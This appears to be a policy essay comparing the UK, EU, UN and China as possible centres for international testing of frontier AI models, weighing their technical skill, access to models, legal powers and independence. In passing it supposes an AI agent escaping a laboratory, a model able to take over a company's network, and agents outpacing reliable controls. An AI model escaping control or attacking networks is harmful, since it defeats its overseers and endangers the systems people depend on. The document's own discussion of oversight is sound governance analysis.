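The United States has most of the leading developers but shows little interest in coordinating how other countries test their models. The United Kingdom, the European Union, the United Nations and China each have some claim to that role. A centre would need staff who can test frontier models, access to those models before release, and legal power to require that access if a developer refuses. It would also need members from much of the world and enough independence that no single government could redirect it.

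### The United Kingdom

Britain already coordinates the Network, and Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants Britain to do more. He told reporters on his way to the UN General Assembly in September, "I think we can be an honest broker." According to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*, he cited Britain's close ties with the United States, its improving relationship with the EU and its "decent relations" with China and India.

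Britain's best qualification for being the centre is its technical skill, and the government is paying for more of it. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn Budget, including an extra £120 million for UK AISI and £165 million for work on biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the biological work with up to £200 million in model credits and access. That will help the scientists, but it is also a large gift to the government from two companies whose models its institute tests.

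UK AISI has the best access of any foreign tester. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) says it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The White House's request in September showed how easily that access can lapse. The institute also had its own testing incident in July 2026, which it disclosed publicly.

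During 2026 Britain signed agreements with three partners:

- **Australia.** A memorandum links UK AISI with Australia's new institute for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.
- **Canada.** On 13 October the two governments renewed a partnership from 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan compatible standards that would let countries recognise good security practices. They will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.
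- **Norway.** On 12 November ministers signed a statement of intent under which UK AISI and AI Norway, a government body, would share what they know about testing and about the risks of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* specifies that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

These agreements look like the start of a hub, and they extend slightly beyond the Network by including Norway. But the published accounts do not mention giving any partner access to an unreleased model. Five Eyes is a natural channel for sharing dangerous findings, though it leaves out six of the Network's ten members. The United States also belongs to Five Eyes, so Britain might find it awkward to use that channel for a finding that Washington wanted to keep quiet.

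Britain has brought together a much wider group for the International AI Safety Report, the Bletchley project for which UK AISI provides the secretariat. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, more than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 governments nominated members to its advisory panel. The report reviews existing research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks. It does not recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to take part. The report is good evidence that Britain can organise experts, but weaker evidence that the same governments would accept British test results.

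### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's larger plan relies on the G20. Britain takes over its presidency after the Florida summit in December 2026, and he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. At the UN he recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis. These groups agreed principles that each country then put into effect, he said, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

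The prime minister gave the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, lists his four principles. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and not be available to bad actors. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offers other countries UK AISI's expertise and promises that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the Florida summit.

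Independent checks inside laboratories would go well beyond anything the Network does now. But Burnham has so far only asked companies to cooperate, and UK AISI still cannot compel them to. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading laboratories and that some people there wanted governments to intervene.

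The G20's record suggests that he can get an agreement, though probably a soft one. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no portrayal of AI as a race or rivalry. But the G20's 2019 AI principles are non-binding, and a compact would need American consent. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

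Some governments might not see Britain as an honest broker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI suits the role because neither AI superpower created it. But ABC Color reports that Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States in his UN speech, and UK AISI describes its audience as policymakers in Britain and "allied governments". Chinese officials could reasonably regard it as the best of the laboratories aligned with the United States.

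Britain's institute does at least speak openly to its own government. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI, and his office published it the next day. The institute warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American evaluators currently have much less freedom to publish. But Burnham agreed with the institute, so the episode does not show what would happen to a warning that embarrassed him.

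### The European Union

The EU has the legal right to inspect that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act gives it four main powers, which it would normally use in this order:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand a provider's technical documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can demand access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
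3. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing an evaluation, but it would face no fine for turning down UK AISI.

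These powers also let the AI Office criticise a company without fear of losing access to its next model. The law applies equally to developers that dislike testing. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, so it does not rely only on voluntary disclosure.

Voluntary access still has advantages. A company that wants a tester's help may lend engineers, remove safeguards and answer informal questions, while one under investigation will probably send its lawyers and hand over what the law requires. Voluntary testing can also start earlier. The AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, and its rules apply to models that they place on the European market, so UK AISI may have finished its tests before the AI Office has grounds to open an evaluation. The AI Office might have no authority over a model that a company uses only in its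 own American offices.

Sharing information would also be difficult. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but most of the Network's institutes are not regulators. The AI Office might therefore be unable to tell other members things they need to know.

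The AI Office's technical record is weaker than its legal position, since it ran models in one of the Network's joint exercises and led none. It does better on independence, because it has the backing of 27 governments and none can rewrite its mission alone. European law can still be affected by pressure, however. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU deferred the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The rules for frontier models are separate, but a developer might hope that they will be deferred too.

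### The United Nations

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* says the General Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation and share good practice. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

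The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also presented its first report at the Dialogue. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups. The report covers the dangers of frontier models and many other subjects, including jobs, the environment, human rights and children's safety. The panel warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It added that governments need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may come too late.

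The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel and the Dialogue cannot make a company hand over a model or a document, or order a government to act on what they hear. They also have no laboratory in which to settle disagreements between institutes. The panel can report research findings to every government, but it depends on others to do the research.

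Their mandates are also short. The panel has three years, and the Dialogue has authority to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, specialists doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. One compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions instead of inventing new ones. The UN could do this soon, provided those institutions take part.

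### China's alternative

China is building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in China. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that the United States is not among the signatories.

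WAICO has too little support to be called an "empire". In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, participants noted that it had no Western signatories and few African ones, and they saw more display than firm commitment. Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperating on innovation and helping countries that want to build their own AI. That differs from testing frontier models, but the two roles could overlap later, since an action plan that the Chinese government released at the same conference includes security governance among its eight subjects.

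China has capable testers. In 2024 Adan and colleagues identified several possible partners for foreign institutes. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab built both OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and a set of test questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, evaluates models through a programme called Fangsheng. Tsinghua University has a policy institute whose leaders have repeatedly expressed concern about extreme risks.

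China had no official national institute when they wrote. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it links existing bodies rather than being a single government laboratory like UK AISI. In Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese testing body CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks.

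The Chinese state also has legal power over its developers, since its 2023 rules require a security assessment for many public chatbots. Much of that assessment concerns forbidden content, and WAICO does not have the state's legal power. A centre in Shanghai would have no better claim to access American models than one in London, and probably a much worse one.

### Should the Network admit China?

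China already takes part in some of these discussions. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (GZERO Media, *From Sunak to Starmer*) but did not join the smaller group that founded the Network.

Much of the case for admitting China to the Network is practical. According to the UN panel, China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second to the United States, which has 75%. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could attack computers anywhere. Adan and colleagues add that broader membership would make the Network more legitimate and reduce the chance that countries adopt incompatible safety standards. Chinese models also matter to members that will never build their own, because some firms choose them when American models are too expensive or unavailable.

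However, the members would have to decide what they could safely discuss in front of a rival government. If they withheld their more sensitive test methods, a larger Network might share less than a smaller one. The United States might also object or leave. Since the Network works by general agreement, one determined opponent could probably block an application.

Adan and colleagues suggested two compromises. China could become a non-voting associate member under their tiered design, or the Network could admit particular Chinese scientists and institutions as observers, starting with fixed-term projects so that any failure would not last long.

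Admitting China as an observer seems the better option for now. Most of what the Network has produced since its renaming is public guidance, so a Chinese observer would learn few secrets from helping to write the next edition. It would also give members a known contact if something went wrong. Members depend less on China than on the United States for access to models, because many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. But Tanner and colleagues report a shift in China towards staged releases under commercial pressure, and if it continues, foreign testers will need permission there as well.

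### Countries without developers

Admitting China would add another country that builds frontier models, but it would do nothing for the many more countries that only use them. If all 27 EU states are counted, the Network's members include 35 of the UN's 193 countries (18%), and only one is African. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

The UN panel's report supports the Atlantic Council's complaint that a few countries control the AI everyone uses. It argues that countries are divided by their ability to influence AI's development as well as by their access to the finished product. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several specialists saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for the governments of poorer countries to shape global rules.

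These governments may also want help with skills, equipment and institutions (capacity-building), which the Network does not offer. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before Geneva, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A centre that mainly tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would address safety. WAICO promises to help countries build their own AI, which is closer to what governments asked for and may explain some of its appeal, even if it has delivered little so far.

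Adding seats alone would not solve this. Adan and colleagues accept that new members may have less expertise and weaker computer security, and they think it could be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join. They mention regional institutes as a remedy. An institute shared by several East African countries could employ enough specialists to run its own tests in Swahili. So far, Kenya has mostly supplied the questions and marked the answers.

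### Could they divide the work?

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access before release | Legal power | Breadth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strongest public testing record | Good, but developers or Washington can end it | None over developers | Network members and a few bilateral partners | One government, with close American ties |
| European Union | Less proven | No general right | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict and fine | 27 countries | No single government in control |
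| United Nations | Expert panel but no laboratory | None | None over developers | 193 countries | No single government in control, but needs the large powers' cooperation |
| China, with WAICO | Capable Chinese laboratories; WAICO untested | Probably good for Chinese models, poor for American ones | China's own law; no known WAICO powers | 29 signatories, none Western | China proposed it and hosts it |

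Britain and the EU have the most to gain from working together, because Britain is stronger in testing and the EU has stronger legal powers. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a company's network, and the developer releases it anyway. British officials can only warn people. If they could also alert the AI Office, it could demand the developer's records, order its own evaluation and, if necessary, restrict the model throughout the EU. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts. British testers would be well qualified, but European officials would have to be willing to choose people from outside the EU.

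For that to work, Britain's agreements with developers would have to let it share serious findings with the AI Office. Companies might respond by showing UK AISI less, since a confidential test could now lead to a fine. Britain could make this less likely by promising to alert the AI Office only when it has found a severe risk and the developer has declined to fix it before release.

The UN could handle the work that needs every country. Adan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the Network could offer the UN speed and expertise and gain legitimacy and wider participation in return. The scientific panel could present the institutes' published findings to every government, while the International AI Safety Report kept its closer focus on advanced models. Bengio chairs both, so they should at least be able to avoid duplicating research. WAICO could help its members run public tests in their own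 languages, and the results would be useful in London and Brussels whatever people there thought of WAICO's founder.

The main obstacle to another centre is competition for prestige. Burnham wants an agreement named after Manchester, and China wants to lead an alternative to the American order. Each new forum also competes for the same ministers and specialists, and poorer countries have the fewest to send.

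Britain could take UK AISI's proposed standards to the UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027, six months before G20 leaders meet in Manchester. Countries outside the G20 could then object while there was still time to change the text.
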